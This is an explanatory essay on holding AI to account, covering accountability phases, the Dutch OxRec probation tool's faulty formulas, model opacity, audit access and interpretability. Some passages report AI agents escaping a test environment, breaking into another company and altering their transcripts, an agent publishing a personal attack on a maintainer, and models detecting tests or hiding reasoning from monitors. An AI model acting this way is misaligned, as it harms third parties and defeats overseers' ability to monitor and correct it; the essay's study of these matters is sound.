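# Opacity, information asymmetry and algorithmic deference in holding AI to account

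## Actors, forums and the three phases of accountability

Accountability is an arrangement in which a person or organisation must explain its conduct to someone with a claim to ask about it, and may face consequences if the explanation is poor. Ministers answer to parliaments, public authorities to courts, and companies, more loosely, to customers and the press. This works only if whoever is asking can find out what happened and then question it. AI systems make both harder. Even a model's makers may be unable to reconstruct why it produced a given output. Companies withhold much of what they do know, courts and regulators often lack the skill or staff to examine what they receive, and officials who should check an output sometimes just accept it.

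A recent Dutch case illustrates this arrangement. The probation service in the Netherlands advises prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted offenders, including how likely they are to reoffend. Since 2018 it has used a tool called OxRec for this, according to Struijs and Van Bruggen (2026), a written exchange between a member of parliament and the state secretary for justice. The government's public Algorithm Register, in its entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, describes it as a questionnaire and tool for estimating the likelihood of recidivism. On 12 February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate reported that the software contained swapped formulas and that the tool had therefore never predicted reoffending accurately. According to the inspectorate's press release, which Privacy-Web carried in English, about a quarter of the recommendations contained a wrong risk assessment,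 and the service used the tool some 44,000 times a year. If that share holds for a typical year, prosecutors and judges were getting roughly 11,000 faulty assessments annually. The tool often underestimated the risk, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). The inspectorate also found variables that could lead to discrimination. It told the service to repair the tool quickly or suspend it, and the service paused it the same day.

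### The definition and its phases

Much of the writing on AI and accountability takes its vocabulary from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether a given official or agency was subject to accountability at all. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an *actor* must explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. In the OxRec case, the probation service is the actor, and the inspectorate, parliament and the courts are forums. The probation worker who reads a score and may depart from it is an *overseer*, someone responsible for checking a system's outputs before or after they take effect.

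Account-giving has three phases. In the *information phase*, the actor tells the forum what it did and how. In the *debate phase*, the forum questions that account and the actor gives its reasons (some authors call this explanation or justification). In the *consequences phase*, the forum passes judgement, and sanctions or redress may follow. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in his definition because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He deliberately chose the loose word "consequences" to cover forums that cannot impose formal penalties. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anybody but still get people compensated, and an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to apply pressure.

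Each phase depends on the one before it. Members of the Dutch parliament questioned the government about the probation algorithms in July 2020, after a press report that they might lead to ethnic profiling. The responsible minister replied in writing in August (Dekker, 2020), when the tool had been in use for about two years. But a forum can ask only about problems it has some reason to suspect, and the members had been alerted only to possible profiling. The inspectorate announced the swapped formulas more than five years later, after an inspection. Consequences also depend on the earlier phases. Madalina Busuioc (2020), whose *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* did most to apply Bovens's scheme to AI in government, points out that redress begins with diagnosing the failure. An offender cannot contest a wrong score without learning that it was wrong, so the complaints that would have alerted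 others are never made.

The first phase also depends partly on the threat of sanctions. Andrew Kun (2025) notes in *Can AI be Accountable?* that a forum may sanction an actor for refusing to respond as well as for what the response reveals. An actor that expects no penalty for silence has little reason to respond.

Accountability is not the same as transparency, although people use the words interchangeably. Publishing information helps a forum, but Bovens excludes it from the definition because publication need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. For example, anyone can read the OxRec register entry. In the version last changed on 16 February 2026, four days after the inspectorate's findings, the space for an impact assessment still read "Field not filled in". A forum could have asked why, but publishing the entry did not oblige anyone to ask. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of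 Accountability*, traces part of the confusion to a second meaning of "accountable", as praise for an official or firm that behaves openly and fairly. A company can choose to be accountable in that sense, but the narrower sense at issue with AI requires somebody who can call the company to account whether or not it agrees.

### Information asymmetry and opacity

Part of the difficulty is much older than AI. People delegate tasks largely because they lack the time or skill to do them, and whoever does the work then sees things that whoever delegated it does not. Principal–agent theory, used in economics and political science, studies what happens when a principal hands a task to an agent whose interests may differ from its own. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies the theory to AI and finds that its vocabulary transfers naturally. The actor knows more about its own conduct than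 the forum can find out, an advantage called *information asymmetry*. Kun points out that a forum can often get the details only with the cooperation of the party it is examining.

Not every forum has delegated work to the actor it holds to account. Bovens observes that a court is not the principal of the agency it judges, nor is a professional association the principal of its members. Information asymmetry therefore also affects outsiders, who probably start out knowing even less about the actor's work than an employer would.

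Busuioc claims that AI compounds the ordinary problem of information asymmetry. When a parliament questions a ministry about a decision, somebody in the ministry usually knows why it was taken, and the difficulty is getting that person to explain. The designers of a deep neural network, a model that passes its input through many layers of learned calculation, may themselves be unable to tell which parts of the input drove a given output. A forum could then compel the actor to hand over everything it has and still not get an answer. The public body that uses the system is often even less able to explain it than the designers are, because it bought the model from a supplier and employs experts in probation or welfare rather than in machine learning.

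Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity, and later writers have mostly kept her division. The first is deliberate secrecy by a firm or state body, usually called *proprietary secrecy* when the motive is commercial. The second is lack of technical skill, since a judge or official may be unable to read the code even when it is available. The third is *technical opacity*, where the scale of machine-learning models and the way they work can prevent even a skilled reader with full access from understanding them.

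Distinguishing the sources of opacity matters because their remedies differ. A disclosure order addresses secrecy but does not help a judge who cannot read code. An expert witness can help the judge, but even an expert cannot simply read a reason off millions of interacting weights. In practice, a defendant's lawyer may face all three problems in one case, having to get past a trade-secret claim, then find someone who can read the material, and then learn that it contains no intelligible reason.

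OxRec fits Burrell's scheme only partly. The tool scores answers to a questionnaire, using factors such as age, sex and criminal history. Swapped formulas are an ordinary software error that a competent person with access can find, as the inspectorate did, so the scale of the model can hardly explain why the error lasted from 2018 to 2026. Users' lack of skill may be part of the explanation. It is also possible that for most of those years nobody with the right skills had the job of checking the tool. That would be a failure of the forums and would have little to do with how readable the system was.

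### Who answers, and for what

Accountability for AI can mean two different relationships. In one, a developer or public body answers to an outside forum for a system that it built or used. Busuioc includes both traditional forums, such as courts, parliamentary committees and ombudsmen, and purpose-built ones, such as AI audit and standards bodies. In the other, the forum is the user or organisation that set the system to work, and it examines the conduct of an *AI agent*, a system that pursues a task by taking actions with tools. An agent might restart a service on a computing cluster, or query a company's infrastructure and update an incident record.

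Kun describes the second relationship, in which the AI itself is held to account. His model starts when a person delegates a task, continues through request, response, debate, judgement and sanction, and ends with an update to the AI. He adds that work on accountable AI tends to focus on the request and response, and often leaves out the debate.

It is doubtful that an AI agent can occupy that role. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) compares it with human operators, who know that their conduct can affect their own future. That knowledge makes delegation more stable before anything has gone wrong. When an AI agent errs, the response takes place among the people who run the system, outside the process that selected the action. An update of the kind Kun describes may well improve later behaviour, so the forum has some power, though it is closer to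 an owner's power over a faulty machine than to a court's power over a defendant.

The user is also an incomplete forum. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it studied. The people affected were rarely notified or given a way to challenge the act. The person who grants an agent permission is often not the person who needs a remedy, so a user may have no complaint about an agent that has harmed someone else.

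Busuioc focuses on the more common case in government, in which a system informs a decision and a human makes it. She argues that such a decision has two parts, each of which needs its own account. The first is the output, which means explaining how the system was designed, what data and value choices went into it, and how it arrived at this result. The second is what the human did with the output.

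For OxRec, the first part is now fairly clear, but the second is not. In March, Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2026), the justice ministry's branch for sentencing and protection, passed on to parliament the probation service's position that the algorithms are not decisive, do not replace professional judgement, and serve as a kind of mirror while a worker prepares the advice. If workers used the score that way, many of the faulty assessments may have done little harm, because workers would have set aside scores they found implausible. If they mostly wrote down what the tool produced, the harm was much larger. The service says its policy sets out this role for the algorithms, but a policy is only evidence of what workers should do. To establish what they did, a forum would need records of how often they departed from the score, and why.

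The second part involves *algorithmic deference*, which means accepting a system's output without examining it, whatever the cause. One cause is automation bias, a tendency to follow an automated aid despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. Other causes are less psychological, as a worker may lack the time or information to check. Busuioc worries that AI reduces people's inclination to question an output as well as their ability to, but she concedes that in 2020 robust studies of the effect on actual decision-makers were lacking.

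An output can be open to debate even when it contains no error. Designers have to choose what a system should favour, and Busuioc regards these choices as political. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score that US courts use. Its critics and defenders relied on different definitions of fairness, which a single score generally cannot satisfy at once. The OxRec variables that could lead to discrimination raise a similar issue. A forum can settle the question of the swapped formulas by establishing that the swap happened, but the probation service has to give reasons for including or excluding a variable that improves prediction and also tracks disadvantage.

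Busuioc is firm that the accountable actor remains human. Part of her reasoning, that there had been little discernible progress towards human-level AI, is now dated, since agents carry out long sequences of work with minimal human involvement. The rest does not depend on how capable AI is. Administrators owe citizens reasons for their decisions and cannot pass that duty to a supplier or a model. Managers who buy a system are responsible for demanding one that lets their staff give reasons, and officials who rely on its output must understand broadly how it works and where it fails.

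### Missing norms

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022), the philosopher of technology Deborah Johnson agrees that humans should be held accountable but objects to the emphasis on opacity. She thinks the public discussion has focused so much on making algorithms transparent that it has neglected the people and institutions any accountability would consist of. She draws a comparison with a collapsed bridge. Once investigators find that a beam failed, they ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the designers specified the wrong dimensions, the builders installed it incorrectly, or somebody let too much weight onto the bridge. Each question points to a different party and, more importantly, to an existing standard that this party should have met. On her account, algorithm design mostly had no such standards. Developers choose data sets, weight a model's features and decide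 when it is accurate enough without any publicly stated norm against which a forum could judge them. She concludes that algorithmic accountability is still "in the making".

Johnson also revises Bovens slightly. His description fits settled practices, in which both sides accept that the actor owes an explanation. She adds that forums can help create this obligation by demanding explanations before anyone has agreed to give them. A company that responds to such a demand, even evasively, partly concedes that it should respond.

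OxRec supports Johnson on an important point, since exposing the error depended more on an investigator with a mandate than on a readable model. It also shows the limit of her objection. Everybody agrees that a formula should be in its proper place, but that norm was no use until the facts came out. Johnson does not deny this; she argues that attention to opacity is insufficient, not that it is mistaken. Written norms have also multiplied since she wrote. The inspectorate judged that OxRec meets the definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act, a law that did not exist in 2022. The evidence on whether practitioners know the norms is less encouraging.

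### Arrangements in which nobody can answer

Some of that evidence comes from *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), which makes a more radical argument. Most research treats gaps in accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits would remove. Nguyen and colleagues argue that in some configurations of people, systems and institutions, no party capable of answering is available, so no effort within the configuration can produce accountability. They call this *constitutive AI unaccountability*. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derived 20 such conditions, including responsibility spread over a supply chain, people who are formally responsible but lack the authority to intervene, and systems that act faster than anyone can supervise. One condition appeared in 20 interview passages but in none of the papers: practitioners were unaware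 of the standards meant to govern their work, or had no contact with them. This is roughly Johnson's complaint, applied to how norms reach practitioners rather than how they are written.

Nguyen and colleagues then turned the conditions into 20 diagnostic questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that individuals can run themselves. Early in 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to the code of matplotlib, a widely used Python library. A maintainer rejected it, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had used a human-seeming identity on several sites, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. About a quarter of the online comments the maintainer saw sided with the agent. Nguyen and colleagues detected 17 of the 20 conditions.

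The count is less impressive than it looks because several of the questions ask whether the AI system is a legal person, is a natural person, or can understand or experience consequences. The answer is no for every AI system in use, however well governed, so any of them would automatically meet a few of the conditions. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one case and that the system's unusual autonomy may have inflated the result. The incident also doesn't clearly fit the phrase "regardless of effort". An operator who stays hidden for a week is a serious problem for the person attacked, but registering agents or having the hosting platform check identities might solve it.

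Their discussion is milder than the headline claim, because it places the conditions along a continuum. A firm can fix some by naming a responsible person. New liability rules or different incentives would fix most of the others, though the companies that benefit from current arrangements will resist. Accountability is conceptually impossible only at the far end, where the obstacle is that an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse. For those cases they suggest assigning liability to people regardless of fault, or restricting the system's use. Busuioc and Johnson would probably not object, since neither wanted to hold the machine itself accountable. The more useful finding may be that the conditions weaken some forums but not others. A disclaimer of liability weakens a forum that depends on formal sanctions, but the press can still criticise. Commercial secrecy shuts out the press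 and the public, but a regulator with the power to demand documents can still act.

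## Why a model's workings are hard to inspect

A regulator that orders a company to hand over a large AI model receives a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers. With some older systems, it would receive rules that a person could check in an afternoon. The difference comes from how each kind of system gets its rules.

### From a scoring rule to a language model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives a rule for predicting whether the police will rearrest a defendant within two years. The rule predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm derived the rule from Florida court records, but a defendant can read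 it, see which line applied to him, and object. He might say that the court miscounted his offences, or ask why being a 20-year-old man should count against someone with no record, and either objection gives the actor something specific to defend.

Other simple systems weigh their inputs. A model with two inputs might compute a score

$$s = b_0 + b_1 \cdot \text{age} + b_2 \cdot \text{prior convictions}$$

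and convert it into a probability of reoffending. The numbers $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the model's *parameters*. The designers leave them blank and *training* fills them in. As Busuioc explains, the algorithm searches past cases for patterns, sets the weight of each factor accordingly, and then applies those weights to cases it has not seen. Each parameter in this small model still means something. For example, $b_2$ is the amount that one more conviction adds to the score of a person of a given age, and a court can ask whether that amount is reasonable.

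A large language model also gets its parameters from training, but there are billions of them and they do a less obvious job. The model receives text as a series of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its parameters, usually called *weights*, start as random numbers. At each step of training, a program runs some text through the model and measures how far the predictions were from the real next tokens, a quantity called the loss, $L$. It then calculates, for every weight $w$, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts the weight in the helpful direction:

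$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Developers repeat this step over enormous amounts of text, then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so nobody chooses their values, and a weight need not correspond to anything a person could name.

In the two-input model, $b_2$ multiplies the number of convictions. In a language model, nearly every weight multiplies a number that was itself computed using other weights, through dozens of layers. The units that compute many of these intermediate numbers are called *neurons*, and the numbers are called *activations*. A single weight can't be interpreted without the rest. Even its position in the file is arbitrary, because someone could swap two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections,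 and the model would give exactly the same outputs. The file is also too long for a person to read. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model of modest size, has about 35 billion parameters, which would take more than 1,100 years to read at one per second.

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, have hoped to read networks the way one reads a computer program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes two obstacles. First, a neuron may contribute to several unrelated features, depending on the context. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and often train a second model to separate the mixture into cleaner components. The second obstacle would remain even if that separation were perfect. The components communicate through a shared channel that is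 too narrow to keep them all apart, so a large weight can connect two components that never act together on real text. Such a connection looks like part of a mechanism but is useless or even harmful to the model's performance. Researchers had found that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, went unused across millions of tokens. To study the problem, Turner and colleagues trained a model with a single layer.

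Publishing a model's code is of limited help, because most of it describes generic arithmetic, and the same code with different weights would be a different model. Publishing the weights as well helps more. A forum that also has the exact input and settings can usually rerun the model and check whether it produced the disputed output. It can then remove an applicant's nationality from the input and see whether the answer changes, which may be much of what a court needs in a discrimination case. But the rerun consists of billions of multiplications, none of which is a choice that the forum could ask the actor to defend.

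### What each level of access allows

What a forum can report depends on what it can access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take three terms from software testing (black-, grey- and white-box access) and add a fourth, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how a developer built and deployed the system.

| What the forum has | What it can do | What it still cannot establish |
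|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Run standard tests, try to provoke failures, change one detail of an input and compare the outputs | That a failure never occurs, or whether the model or a separate filter blocked a request |
| Some internal activity (grey-box), such as selected activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens | See how close the model came to a different answer, or look for signs of a concept that the output does not mention | Anything that depends on internals the developer has not released |
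| Weights (white-box) | Calculate inputs that cause failures, switch internal parts off, train the model further to look for hidden abilities | What data the model learned from, and why the developer made the choices it did |
| Training data and records (outside-the-box) | Trace a fault to a data set or a decision, and see what the developer's own tests found | How the finished model behaves, unless the forum can also run it |

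Access to training data and records is separate from access to the model, so a forum could have either without the other. For accountability, the documents may well matter more, because a forum judges the actor's conduct. Internal test reports record what the company knew when it released the model, and the weights do not. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that such reports show how a developer responded to its own findings, and that documentation can show why it chose one design over another. Access to data has also exposed problems that nobody had noticed from outside, including child-abuse material in widely used training sets.

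### Whether queries are enough

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had mostly worked by querying them. Casper and colleagues argued at the time against relying on queries, starting with the number of possible inputs, which is far too large for anyone to cover. An auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that there isn't one. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and their guesses affect the result. They will probably miss a backdoor, for instance, which is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

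An auditor who has the weights can search much more efficiently for inputs that produce forbidden outputs. The calculation used in training to work out how to change each weight can also be used to work out how to change an input so that a forbidden output becomes more likely. For language models, the result is often gibberish that no tester would think of typing. The auditor can also train the model further. Developers train models to withhold dangerous abilities, but in several experiments cited by Casper and colleagues, further training on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo this. An auditor limited to queries might conclude that the ability was gone.

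Casper and colleagues' evidence on attacks is strong, although it also shows that outsiders can get some of the benefit of access to a model's internals without having that access. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from researchers who first developed them on an open model. The argument about reading a model's internals is weaker. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be better evidence against pandering than any set of sample conversations. That seems right in principle, but in practice a classifier may fail because it was looking for the wrong pattern. They acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that scaling up a thorough analysis is an open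 problem.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum access needed for an informative audit, since they produce concrete evidence about the particular system being examined. Queries work whatever the system's internal design, carry less risk than deeper access, and are easy for an auditor to repeat. The paper also argues that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the model behaves the same way under test as in use, and behavioural evidence is harder to interpret when models detect that they may be under test. The two papers largely agree on the main point, since query access can be both necessary and insufficient.

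While lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right about neural networks, because their code reveals little, but that doesn't justify withholding the weights or training records from auditors. For a conventional tool like OxRec, where the fault was in the formulas, reading them is the obvious check.

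The more serious objection to deeper access is that models or trade secrets might leak. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that would let auditors run any analysis on the developer's own servers without being able to copy the weights. Alternatively, auditors could work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities, under confidentiality terms like those that bind financial auditors. Designing an interface that is flexible enough for a rigorous audit and still secure remained a research problem in 2024, partly because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from certain combinations of the model's internal values.

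In one of 2026's most serious incidents, outside investigators had less than the minimum access. In July, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a personal blog post about METR's report, the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had looked into ways of altering their transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

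Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable only because nobody had read it. The lack of access was clearly a problem, because with a working copy investigators could at least have tested whether the behaviour recurred under other conditions. They might not have learned much from the internals, though. Henry concedes that the available tools work poorly on long episodes like this one, in which a large model acts in a complicated environment.

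### Using a simpler model instead

Rudin would avoid much of this difficulty by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Her main example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which scores a person's risk of reoffending. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it, and courts in several US states have consulted it on bail and sentencing. Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered its secrecy in the Loomis case.

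In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested how much COMPAS's method added. They used records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which showed who had reoffended within two years. COMPAS's predictions were correct for 65.4% of the defendants. Dressel and Farid then trained a model of the kind set out above on 80% of the records, using only age and total previous convictions as inputs, and tested it on the rest. Across 1,000 random splits of the records, it was right 66.8% of the time, and adding five more inputs didn't improve this.

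These accuracies are close enough to treat as equal, and neither is impressive. About 45% of the defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time. The data came from a single county, and equal accuracy doesn't settle the dispute over whether COMPAS is fair. Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as a tool with 137 inputs, but Equivant replied that its risk score used six. If Equivant was right, COMPAS was much simpler than outsiders had assumed, and secrecy was a larger part of the problem than technical opacity.

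Rudin concludes from results like this that a more accurate model need not be harder to understand, though many people assume it must be. For data in labelled columns, such as age or number of convictions, she finds that complex methods are often little or no more accurate than simple ones. Her explanation is that many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. She also thinks that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely accurate, because if it were, it could replace the model. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

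Even the weaker version would change the debate phase, because the actor would have to explain why it had passed over a model that people could read. Busuioc recommends that public bodies prefer interpretable models to both secret and technically opaque ones. Rudin admits that finding a good simple model can take more computation and more knowledge of the subject than training a complex one, and that a company may struggle to charge for a very simple rule.

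How well Rudin's argument applies in 2026 depends on the task. A general-purpose language model can read a 200-page case file, answer questions about it and draft a letter. No two-input model can do the same, so the choice for such work is between an opaque model and a person. But an agency may also use a language model to rate applicants or estimate risk simply because it has already bought one. Rudin's question fully applies to those tasks, and the Florida result gives reason to expect that a short formula might do as well.

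A public body could also combine the two by having a language model extract the number of convictions from a file and a published formula turn that number into a score. The model would remain opaque, but an official could check its answer against the file, which is much easier than checking a judgement that someone is dangerous. This works only where the relevant facts fit into a few fields. If the decision depends on whether an asylum seeker's story is credible, extracting fields would leave out most of what matters.

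### Interpretability at the end of 2026

Where no simple model will do, a forum needs better tools for reading complex ones. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had been too pessimistic about how readable these models are. Nick Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, and he helped produce some of the evidence he now rejects. A famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview he gave. From preliminary checks on a language model, he estimates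 that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

A month later, his colleagues published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at each step, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the comparison was with random text, most of which has nothing to do with any particular neuron. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons do have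 several functions.

Some support comes from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron contributed the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

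The strongest reply is that larger models can need many more neurons for each token, even if they need a smaller share of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold because the larger models have so many more. Other critics objected to the claim as a whole. According to the same news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated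 that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

For a forum, the result on size probably matters more than the argument over how many functions a neuron has. Even if every neuron had an accurate one-line label, someone refused a benefit would still need to know how thousands of labelled neurons, acting together on each token, led to the refusal. Labels would help an expert witness look for a mechanism, and might reveal that a neuron associated with ethnicity was active, but they would not give the reason for the refusal.

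Two of the leading research teams have moved away from complete understanding as their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic's monitors for its deployed models already build on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

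*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of these translation tools, which uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild the activations must contain much of the information in them. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found signs that the model was treating some situations as tests without mentioning this in its output. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed to check their case studies with independent methods, and did. A forum that relied on such a description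 would be relying on a second model that is as hard to inspect as the first.

Inspecting a model's workings has become more urgent partly because its written reasoning, an easier source of evidence, is becoming less useful. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it or have another model do so. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute similarly warns, based on its tests of unreleased models, that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), O'Keefe and Winter treat this as a threat to accountability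 and argue that developers should not trade scrutability for capability.

Lindsey also describes a growing need for forensic work after incidents, including explanations that the public can follow. His team has examined several cases of misbehaviour by Anthropic's own models. For a closed model, usually only the developer's staff have the weights, activations and tools to do this work. A court or regulator that wants to know what was happening inside the model therefore has to ask the company whose conduct is in question.

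## Whether explanations of a model's output stand up to questioning

A company that has to account for its model's output can offer a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output. For example, a lender might tell a refused borrower that her low income was the main reason. Much of the debate phase is then about this explanation, because a list of the model's billions of weights would give the forum nothing it could usefully question.

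Questioning an explanation is only worthwhile if the explanation is *faithful*, meaning it reflects what produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can leave out whatever influenced the model. It also treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

### How LIME explains a refused loan

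Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the best-known methods for explaining a model's output, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one on inputs close to a single case. It only needs to query the complicated model, so it works on any kind of model.

Suppose a bank's model estimates that an applicant with a low income and one missed payment has a 0.80 chance of defaulting, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.50. LIME first rewrites her case as ones and zeros that a person can follow, with $z_1 = 1$ for her low income and $z_2 = 1$ for her missed payment. It then creates variants of the case by switching ones to zeros. Here, setting $z_1$ to zero gives her the typical income of the bank's applicants, because an income can't be deleted the way a word in a text can. The bank's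 model scores every variant, and LIME gives more weight to those closer to the real case.

| Variant | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Bank's score | Weight | Simple model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant as she is | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.77 |
| With a typical income | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Without the missed payment | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| With both changes | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

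To measure how badly a simple model $g$ imitates the bank's model $f$, LIME adds up the squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's case, $z$ is a variant and $z'$ is the same variant in ones and zeros. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the variant and the real case grows, and $\sigma$ controls how fast. The explanation is the simple model that keeps the total of error and complexity as small as possible:

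$$\min_{g \in G} \big[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\big]$$

$G$ is the family of simple models under consideration, usually weighted sums, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, which in practice caps the number of factors. In the example, the best weighted sum is

$$g = 0.07 + 0.40\,z_1 + 0.30\,z_2$$

The bank can therefore tell the applicant that her low income added 40 percentage points to her score and her missed payment added 30. A real application has more factors, and LIME samples variants at random instead of listing every possible variant.

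The last column of the table doesn't match the bank's scores because the two factors compound each other. A missed payment adds 40 points for someone on a low income (0.80 against 0.40) but only 10 for someone on a typical one (0.30 against 0.20). A weighted sum allows only one number per factor, and the compromise of 30 is wrong for both. Ribeiro and colleagues accept, like Rudin, that such an approximation is rarely completely faithful to the model. They add that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful explanation of this simple kind. They suggest estimating how poorly the explanation fits the model and showing that to the user.

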